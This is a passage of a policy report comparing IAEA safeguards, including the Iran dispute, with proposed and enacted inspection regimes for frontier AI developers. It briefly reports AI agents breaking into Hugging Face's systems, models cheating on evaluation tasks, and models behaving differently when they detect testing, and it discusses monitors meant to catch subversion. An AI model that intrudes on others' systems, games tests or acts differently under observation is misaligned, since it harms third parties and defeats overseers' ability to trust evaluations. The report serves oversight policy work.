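Renewed access would not immediately close the gap. Iran's special report would give inspectors a figure to compare with what they find. But if some of the uranium is under rubble, or if Iran has moved it several times, inspectors may struggle to tell whether a shortfall is a loss, a measurement problem or a diversion. They would also lack the continuous record of seals, cameras and visits they normally rely on.

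Tension rose again in February 2026, and the IAEA's position did not improve. On 10 June the Board demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026). In September the Board referred Iran's case to the UN Security Council for the first time since 2006. Of the 35 members, 23 voted in favour, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions.

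Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, denied that his country had suspended its obligations. He said it could not carry them out in the circumstances the attacks had created, as ABC Color's *Irán tacha de "contraproducente" resolución del OIEA sobre su falta de cooperación* (2026) reports. Russia and China, which can both veto action in the Security Council, argued in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and would make matters worse.

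Iran also warned Western governments against turning the agency into an instrument of war, and pointed out that Israel had attacked a day after the Board's resolution of June 2025. The timing gives Iran an argument against reporting where its uranium is, even though it does not prove that the resolution led to the attack. The argument is stronger because President Trump has said he is ready to strike a fortified underground site near Natanz. Grossi complained that Iran would not talk or cooperate until it had a wider political settlement, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026). If he is right, no change in the technical plan will bring inspectors back.

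### Russia's "experiment" and the conferences of 2026

Russia raised the state-level concept again at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, while condemning the attacks on Iran. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, it called on the IAEA's leadership to submit a comprehensive report to the Board "for its consideration and decision". Until then, it argued, state-level approaches remained "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States". This was a harder line than in 2014, when Berdennikov called the IAEA's supplement a good working basis.

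The IAEA has had state-level approaches for more than 130 states for years, and they cover nearly all the nuclear material in CSA states, so the word "experiment" does not fit the practice. "Interested States" is also misleading, because the Secretariat does not wait for a state to volunteer. Russia, whose government calls the practice an experiment, was one of the 13 countries whose experts advised on state-level implementation and the standard times.

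Russia has a better case on authority. The Board took note of the 2013 and 2014 reports without deciding whether to approve the concept for all states. The 2018 report covered only states under integrated safeguards. When the Secretariat introduced coverage goals and performance targets, which now determine how many visits a state receives, it explained them to Board members informally. A government could support the new procedure and still think the Board should have voted on it.

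The Secretariat replies that it needs no new decision because the revised procedure follows the 2013 and 2014 reports and neither changes nor reinterprets the rights and obligations of states. It regards deciding how often to inspect as part of carrying out agreements that the Board has already approved. The General Conference of 2024 again welcomed the clarifications in the 2014 supplement and noted the Secretariat's intention to keep the Board informed.

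The disagreement would be easier to settle if the Board still reached most decisions by consensus. Judging by its votes on Iran, a formal vote on the concept might well go against Russia, but a divided vote would not reassure the governments that fear political bias. The Secretariat has little incentive to ask for a vote, which could also lead to amendments. Russia can keep calling the approach provisional as long as no vote takes place.

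Neither of the 2026 conferences resolved the matter. Disputes prevented progress at the review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The review conference could not have given Russia the decision it wanted anyway, because that decision is the Board's to make.

The IAEA's General Conference met from 14 to 18 September, a few days after the Board had referred Iran to the Security Council. According to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), delegations failed to agree on any of the five traditional resolutions that guide the Secretariat's work, including the one on safeguards. Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports, citing the Egyptian foreign ministry,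 that the conference did adopt a separate Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East.

The lack of a safeguards resolution in 2026 affects the openness that critics of the concept have asked for. The Director General described the performance targets and the 45 revised approaches in 2025 because the 2024 resolution had asked for a report. The Secretariat has no new request for a report in 2027, although it can still report on its own initiative.

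## Proposals and laws for inspecting AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No international body inspects the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), although several proposals would create one modelled on the IAEA. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that place extra duties on some developers. Two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given outside evaluators access to internal systems. The designers of an inspection scheme must decide which developers to examine and how closely. The IAEA could start from kilograms of plutonium and uranium, but AI has no agreed equivalent measure.

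### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than human experts. This authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, while companies below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They did not say whether two companies above the threshold would receive the same amount of inspection. They suggested that companies could start by following such rules voluntarily and that individual countries could then adopt them.

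Later proposals describe inspectors' work in more detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would first rely on information from governments and later try out inspections of data centres. Inspectors might check only a random selection of chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Random checks work well on large sites because the number of racks to check barely grows with the size of the site. To have a 90% chance of finding tampering that affected 5% of the racks, an inspector would need to check about 45 of them, whether the data centre held two thousand or twenty thousand. The proposal also suggests that controls on chip exports could encourage countries to join.

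*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists many plans of this kind, including one it attributes to Robinson (2025) that calls for the United Nations to convene an agency and for the United States and China to negotiate its first version by 2028. The survey also cites a warning by Wasil and colleagues that international agreements are hard to enforce when relations between powerful states are tense. The IAEA's loss of access to Iran's enriched uranium is a recent example.

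Some proposals would limit AI development as well as monitor it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with numerical thresholds, which its commentary describes as guesses that need further study. It suggests governments could settle such details outside the treaty, as the NPT left inspection procedures to agreements between the IAEA and each country. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but the nuclear precedent suggests it would only postpone the argument over equal treatment. Governments accepted the 1971 model agreement, and in 2014 they were still disputing how the IAEA should apply it.

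*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a threshold of training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. It notes that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than legislation does. In one draft, by Miotti and Wasil, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

Detecting violations by a government would be harder than checking a company under domestic law. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and potentially billions more on defeating verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and sets out six layers of verification, but finds it largely unclear how to combine mechanisms so that each covers the weaknesses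 of the others. It adds that researchers have not examined many practical questions in detail. One such question is how to divide inspectors' time among countries or companies, which the IAEA took decades to answer for its own inspections.

### How existing laws sort developers

Legislators have already had to choose triggers for closer scrutiny. The table includes the voluntary White House accord for comparison.

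| Rule | Trigger | Who checks | Can officials vary the intensity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints | Yes |
| California's law | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No routine outside check; the attorney general enforces | There are no routine inspections to vary |
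| Illinois SB 315 | The same two thresholds | From 2028, a yearly auditor whom the developer hires | No |
| White House accord | A company's signature | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | No, because the accord is not binding |

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 51 classifies a model as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, its results in capability tests and its number of business users. Developers of models with systemic risk must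 test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who may obtain access to the source code. The Commission may order an evaluation if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act sets no timetable for evaluations, so the Commission could evaluate one company's model twice in a year and a rival's not at all, if it had grounds for each evaluation.

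This arrangement is closer to the state-level concept than to the old Safeguards Criteria. The criteria in Annex XIII serve a similar purpose to the IAEA's six state-specific factors, but the Commission has less control over them because the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block its updates to the list. Berdennikov wanted the IAEA's Board to have a similar power.

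California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is less flexible. It applies to frontier developers, who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as large frontier developers and have greater duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the act does not provide for routine inspection. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

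Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes California's act as its model and says that, in effect, the three state laws cover every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply if users in those states can reach the model. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that one chamber passed and sent to the other, contains detailed rules for audits:

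- from 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance;
- neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result;
- the auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking;
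- within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

From January 2027, a large frontier developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with the state and pay a fee before it develops or operates a frontier model there. This is the closest of the American rules to a licence, although it works more like a register. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives penalties of $1 million, rising to up to $3 million.

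Every large frontier developer in Illinois must undergo one audit a year, and the bill gives officials no power to order a second audit of one company or excuse another. This resembles the uniform rules of the 1970s. But the developer decides much of what the auditor checks, because the audit tests whether it has followed a safety plan it wrote itself. The plan must explain which capabilities the company would consider dangerous and may set several tiers. A company with a vague plan could therefore pass an audit more easily than one with strict commitments.

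The revenue threshold is also only loosely connected to danger. A company with $600 million in revenue and a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations needs an audit, but one with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with ten times as much compute does not. The rule spares small companies an expense, much as the 1971 agreement spared small sites. The nuclear threshold, however, was based on the amount of material at the site, so a poor country with a large stock of plutonium was still subject to inspection.

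### The White House accord and outside evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules. In June, OpenAI had agreed to let the US government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

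The signatories agreed on deadlines in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, citing the White House, that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date. The accord applies to any company that signs it, regardless of the properties of its models, so it covers Nvidia, best known as a chip maker, but not a developer that declines to sign.

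Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more ambitious pledge two weeks before the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. The IAEA had learned a similar lesson in Iraq, where its inspections of declared nuclear material missed a secret weapons programme.

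Anthropic began its access programme for outside evaluators in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. The company plans three tiers of access. METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish.

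OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo has six people at the company for four months. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developer;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
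- no model has attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This method resembles the IAEA's acquisition path analysis. METR will choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved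 list.

METR has broad access at Anthropic and narrower access at OpenAI. The difference comes from what each company would agree to, and no official has judged one to be riskier than the other. The companies also choose their evaluators. States negotiate with the IAEA too, but within limits that its Board approved for all states.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If the six METR employees each worked 220 days a year at Anthropic, they would spend 1,320 days there, almost as many as the 1,375 person-days the IAEA used in all of Japan in 2018. Krell's worry is still reasonable, because an IAEA inspector arrives with a list of fuel assemblies to count, while the evaluators have to work out what to look for in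 a huge volume of documents, test results and training records.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see.

### What could play the part of nuclear material

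An inspectorate that wanted to set inspection effort by rule would need a measure of danger. With the IAEA's significant quantity, inspectors can weigh or measure the material, the figure is the same in every country, and it changes very little because it depends on the physics of a bomb. For AI developers, training compute, measured capability, security and incident record each have some of these advantages, but none has all.

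**Training compute** is the most similar to nuclear material because it depends on physical equipment. A developer calculates it from its own records, and outsiders can check the figure against the developer's chip count and electricity use. OpenAI argued in 2023 that tracking compute and energy could help make an inspectorate workable. Compute can also accumulate quickly. If 100,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so a yearly audit would often come long after they had done so.

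A developer could understate the total by leaving out failed runs or later training. The Illinois bill closes one of these loopholes by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an existing model. But a developer could train a small new model on the answers of a large one. The small model might gain much of the large one's ability, and its training would appear to start a new count.

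The larger problem is that developers learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years and fall below the European threshold a few months later. A state cannot reduce the plutonium it needs for a bomb nearly so fast, and the IAEA's figure has been 8 kg for decades. To account for this problem, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. A fixed compute threshold can still identify the few developers that use the most compute, which is why the 2025 review calls it a filter, but it is a poor guide to which of them is more dangerous.

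**Measured capability** is closer to the danger itself, since it concerns what a model can do. The developer usually measures it, sometimes with help from evaluators who work on the developer's terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model, a problem that does not arise when inspectors measure nuclear fuel. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks, ten of them through a shortcut the test did not intend. Its score is 50% if the evaluator accepts the ten, 40% if it counts them as failures, and 44% if it removes them from the test.

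Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, which Apollo gives as one reason for looking inside the company. A developer could exploit this or choose easy tests. Outsiders have difficulty checking for either because much of the evidence is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the models.

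Capability results also become outdated as soon as the developer trains the model further or gives it better tools. According to NPR, METR has since reported that Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly, which would shorten the useful life of any test result. An equivalent of the significant quantity would be a score above which nobody could rule out that a model would, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. American state laws leave each developer to define its own threshold.

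**Security** is how hard it would be for someone to steal a model or for the model to escape its developer's control. Developers assess their own security, and from 2028 Illinois auditors will check whether large companies have followed the security practices in their plans. A company could tighten security for an announced test and relax it afterwards, and a single new software flaw could suddenly invalidate a good assessment.

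An AI developer's security is more like the quality of a state's accounting system than a quantity of dangerous material. Accounting would also be harder for a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, than for plutonium. A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so counting them would not reveal the theft, whereas taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short.

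**The incident record** has the advantage of covering events rather than predictions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But developers discover and record most incidents themselves, and the legal definitions are narrow. The Illinois bill requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", which includes the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The IAEA's definition of diversion, by contrast, does not require any harm.

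A rule based on reported incidents would also penalise good monitoring. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents in a year, and one detects eight while the other detects two. An inspectorate that allocated effort in proportion to detected incidents would give four times as much attention to the company with the better monitoring. Developers might respond by monitoring less carefully, or by training models in ways that hide warning signs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders analyse a developer's internal incidents and also ask whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour.

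The record becomes outdated in a different way from a test score, because it remains an accurate account of past events after the model that caused them is replaced. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem when it uses its past experience in a state to plan inspections, because a reactor changes much less from year to year.

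## Whether AI licensees should face inspection scaled to perceived risk

If governments licensed AI developers and inspected them, they would have to decide whether to inspect every licensee equally. AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity, so any unequal division would depend partly on officials' judgment about which company is more dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to private information examine developers' practices and verify their safety claims. It selects companies that build the most advanced systems, but accepts that other criteria are possible. How inspectors should divide their time among those companies must be inferred mostly from older kinds of inspection, such as those of reactors, factories and workplaces.

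### The case for scaling

Few people can examine a leading AI developer from the inside. METR has only six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. A public inspectorate would have to compete with the companies for them, and the time its inspectors spent at careful developers would leave less for careless ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how likely auditors are to catch faults in the way companies protect personal data. Suppose a company has 20 controls, the auditor checks eight, and each check has an 80% chance of exposing a fault. The chance of catching a fault in any particular control is 32% in one audit (8/20 × 0.8) and 69% over three yearly audits. The paper recommends improving the checks and aiming them where faults are likely, rather than hiring more auditors. If the auditor knew the fault was in one of ten controls and checked eight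 of those, the chance of catching it in a single audit would double to 64%.

AI developers' precautions also vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety plans of twelve developers. On risk governance, which covers who in the company is responsible for managing risk, the median score was 20%, although the industry had shown that 75% was achievable. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Under equal inspection, a developer with its own auditors would receive as many visits as one without any. The scores are based on written plans, however, so a developer could raise its score by writing a better plan and changing little else.

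Scaling could also give developers a reason to build a good record, by earning them fewer inspections. If each inspector-day takes up two days of the developer's staff time, 100 inspector-days take up 200 staff-days, or nearly a year of one engineer's work. The engineers who can answer an inspector's questions are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing the problems.

The best evidence that targeted inspection works comes from two studies outside AI. In one, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues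 estimated that these chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about each plant's pollution.

The other study concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used a programme that had assigned some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

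Both regulators oversaw many sites and dealt with measurable harms, such as smoke and injuries. An AI inspectorate would have a handful of licensees, and the harms it most wanted to prevent might never have happened before. The studies support targeting in general, but they give little idea of how well anyone could target AI developers.

### The case against

An official who controls risk ratings can use them to punish or favour those being rated. Russia raised this objection to the state-level concept, and it may apply more strongly to AI. A government that licenses a developer may also buy its models, depend on them for defence or be publicly quarrelling with its chief executive. It could add or remove inspectors by changing a rating, without passing a law or making an accusation that the company could contest in court.

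Ratings based on a company's record would also favour established companies. A new AI licensee would have no record, so a cautious inspectorate would probably start it on heavy inspection, much as the IAEA does with states that have not yet received the broader conclusion. The 200 staff-days in the earlier example would be about 2% of the working time of a company with 50 employees and about 0.02% for one with 5,000. The larger company would also have more staff to advise the government on what should count as a good record.

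The most serious objection is that inspectors could miss a hidden violation at a company that officials consider safe. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes this problem in workplace inspection. When OSHA chose sites by their reported injury rates, it often inspected fully compliant companies. It missed companies whose rates were low because they reported injuries inaccurately, or because their hazards had not yet hurt anyone. An AI inspectorate that relied on reported incidents would face the same problem.

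A company that knows it has a low risk rating can also take advantage of the lighter inspection. The rating may have been accurate when officials made it and become wrong because they inspected the company less.

### Three licensees and 300 days

An invented example can show how the gain from a correct rating compares with the loss from a wrong one. Licensees A, B and C share 300 inspector-days a year. If one commits a violation, the chance that inspectors detect it is 1 − exp(−days/size), where size measures how much there is to inspect. A and B have a size of 100 and C has a size of 50. With 100 days at A, inspectors have a 63% chance of detecting a violation there. Another 100 days would raise it to 86%, a much smaller gain.

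Suppose there is exactly one violator. In the table, the inspectorate believes the chances that the violator is A, B or C are 60%, 30% and 10%. The last column gives the result if the true chances are 20%, 60% and 20%.

| Days at A, B and C | Chance of detection at A, B and C | Overall, if the ratings are right | Overall, if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 100, 100, 100 | 63%, 63%, 86% | 66% | 68% |
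| Strongly scaled to risk: 200, 60, 40 | 86%, 45%, 55% | 71% | 55% |
| Mildly scaled to risk: 170, 100, 30 | 82%, 63%, 45% | 73% | 63% |
| In proportion to size: 120, 120, 60 | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 70% |

Strong scaling gains five percentage points over equal shares if the ratings are right and loses twelve if they are wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, the inspectorate should choose it only when at least 70% sure of its ratings.

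Strong scaling also gives A too many inspection days, even by its own risk ratings. The last day at A adds about 0.08 percentage points to the overall chance of detection, while one more day at B would add 0.16. Mild scaling is the best possible split if the ratings are right. It gives B the same 100 days as equal shares and takes A's extra days from C.

Dividing inspection days by size does nearly as well without any ratings. Inspectors have a 70% chance of detecting a violation wherever it occurs, so their suspicions don't need to be correct. The inspectorate would have to be about 93% sure of its ratings to prefer strong scaling to this rule. The rule needs an agreed measure of size, which for AI developers could be staff, computing power or the number of AI agents working inside the company. Officials might disagree about which to use, but they could count any of them.

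The percentages for each licensee can also stand for shares of expected harm. If a violation at A would do far more damage than one at B, the inspectorate has a reason to inspect A more, even if both are equally likely to break the rules. This is a better argument for scaling than suspicion, because it depends on what a company's systems can do rather than on the character of its managers.

### When licensees react to the inspection plan

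The table uses a fixed chance that each licensee breaks the rules, but a licensee may consider how likely inspectors are to notice before deciding whether to break them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar decision by two governments that have agreed to pause work on AI capabilities. Each government does best if it advances while the other pauses, next best if both pause, worse if both advance, and worst if it pauses while the other advances.

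Companies under a common limit might face the same incentives. In an example with invented values, a company that keeps to the limit gets 6. A company that cheats gets 9 if nobody notices in time, and 3 if its rivals find out and start racing. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 9 − 6p on average, which is more than 6 whenever p is below 50%.

If inspection effort is split equally, none of the three licensees would gain by cheating. Strong scaling lowers B's chance of detection to 45%, which makes cheating worthwhile for B. Mild scaling makes it worthwhile for C.

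Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, asked how few resources would deter every violation, with the IAEA as their motivating case. In this example the minimum is about 175 of the 300 days, divided 70, 70 and 35, which gives inspectors just over a 50% chance of detection at each company. The inspectorate could use the other 125 days anywhere without giving any company a reason to violate. With only 150 days it could not deter all three, however it divided them.

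Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, also used game theory to look for a rational basis for dividing inspection among states. They wanted a formal, quantified method because the NPT's original conception stressed objectivity. Such a method lets others check the reasoning, but someone still has to choose the values it uses. Deterring a company that valued winning the race at 12 instead of 9 would require a 67% chance of detection.

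Detection also has to come in time. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government that has broken out cannot be stopped or punished within the period covered. If half of the findings at A arrived too late to act on, the 63% chance of detection under equal shares would mean only about a 32% chance of timely detection, and A would gain by cheating.

Penalties matter as much as inspector-days. In the simplest model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company complies only if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the fine plus its other losses. If compliance costs a developer $10 million and the fine is $3 million, the highest in the Illinois law, the developer would save $7 million by not complying, even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also lost customers or its licence. Without those other losses, no allocation of inspector-days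 would make compliance the less expensive choice.

Finally, the results depend on the assumption that each extra day at a company adds less than the one before. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises Avenhaus and Kilgour's finding that an inspector of two parties should spread the effort over both if returns diminish in this way, but concentrate on one, chosen at random, if each extra day adds more than the one before.

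AI inspection might have increasing returns at first, because inspectors could need weeks to learn how a company's systems work. If the chance of detection at each of three identical companies were (days/300)², splitting 300 days equally would give an 11% chance at each. Spending all 300 days at one company chosen by lot would make detection certain there, so each company would face a 33% chance. A small inspectorate might then do better with one thorough investigation a year than with three shallow ones, and it would not need risk ratings to choose the company.

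### The Reactor Oversight Process

US reactor oversight moved from judgment towards rules at about the time the IAEA was moving the other way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and inspects them for safety and security. Until 2000 it graded operators through a process that had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In April 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, under which every plant receives a baseline level of inspection and published criteria trigger more.

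The baseline began at about 2,165 hours a year per site. It covers seven areas of safety and security called cornerstones, such as emergency preparedness and protection against sabotage. Inspectors grade each significant problem they find as Green (very low significance), White (low to moderate), Yellow (substantial) or Red (high). Operators also report performance indicators every quarter. The NRC uses these results to place each reactor in one of five columns, as set out in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, the manual for the system.

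| Column | What puts a reactor there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every result is Green | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | One or two Whites in the same broad area | An extra inspection to review the operator's analysis of the problem |
| 3 | Three Whites in the same cornerstone or broad area, or one Yellow | A deeper inspection, including an independent check of how far the problem extends |
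| 4 | One Red, several Yellows, or serious problems that persist or affect several cornerstones | A wide-ranging inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners and a written list of required improvements |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | An order to shut down |

For example, a reactor with one White finding is in column 2. If two more Whites appear in the same cornerstone before inspectors close the first, the reactor moves to column 3. It stays there until it passes the deeper inspection, even if inspectors close the first finding sooner.

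When the triggers do not fit a case, the manual lets a regional office ask to do more or less than the column requires, but the office must explain why in a memorandum. The NRC's executive director has to approve the request and inform the commissioners, and the NRC then publishes the memorandum. Staff must also consider whether the rules need changing. The exception changes the response but not the reactor's column, so officials cannot use it to improve or damage a rating.

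Under another rule, an old design fault does not count towards the column if the operator finds it through a voluntary review, fixes it promptly and meets certain other conditions, although inspectors still examine it. The same principle would help with AI incident reports. An AI inspectorate could investigate a problem but leave it out of the developer's rating if the developer had voluntarily found, reported and corrected it.

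The triggers flag few plants. In 2022, 87 of 93 reactors were in column 1 and the other six in column 2, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*. The system has done less well at getting weak plants to improve. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an American advocacy group, found that nearly 20% of operating reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous decade in the poorer columns. It concluded that neither the new process nor the old one was effective.

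### A reactor with green ratings

In 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. A speaker told a U.S. House hearing that less than half an inch of metal remained. Until then, NRC inspectors had given the plant green findings in every area. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* notes that the NRC announced Davis-Besse's rating as a top performer on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins.

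GAO investigated why the inspectors had missed the damage and found that they had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. Triggers do not work when inspectors do not understand the problem, and extra days would have helped only if someone had spent them asking about the signs. Inspectors at an AI developer might misread evidence more easily, because they have far less experience of dangerous faults.

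Inspectors also use judgment when they grade their findings, although the rules for moving between columns based on those grades are mechanical. The NRC's regions once differed widely in how many Green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. Guidance and training narrowed it, but NRC staff still thought inspectors could interpret the line between minor and recordable problems differently.

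### Who sets the baseline

Published triggers make it harder to treat one operator unfairly, but they do not prevent the government from reducing inspection for everyone. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that, together with earlier cuts, would remove 38% of baseline inspection hours. They were responding to a 2024 law and an executive order from President Trump that called for less regulatory burden. If the cut applies to the current 2,012 hours per site, about 1,250 will remain. The commissioners approved the changes on 25 March, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

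The staff had evidence that reactors had become safer. The number of events each year that could have led to serious accidents had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, and findings above Green had averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before. Staff put less weight on the fall in Green findings because it depended partly on where inspectors set the threshold. The count had also reached its low point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, so a low count doesn't prove that there were few problems.

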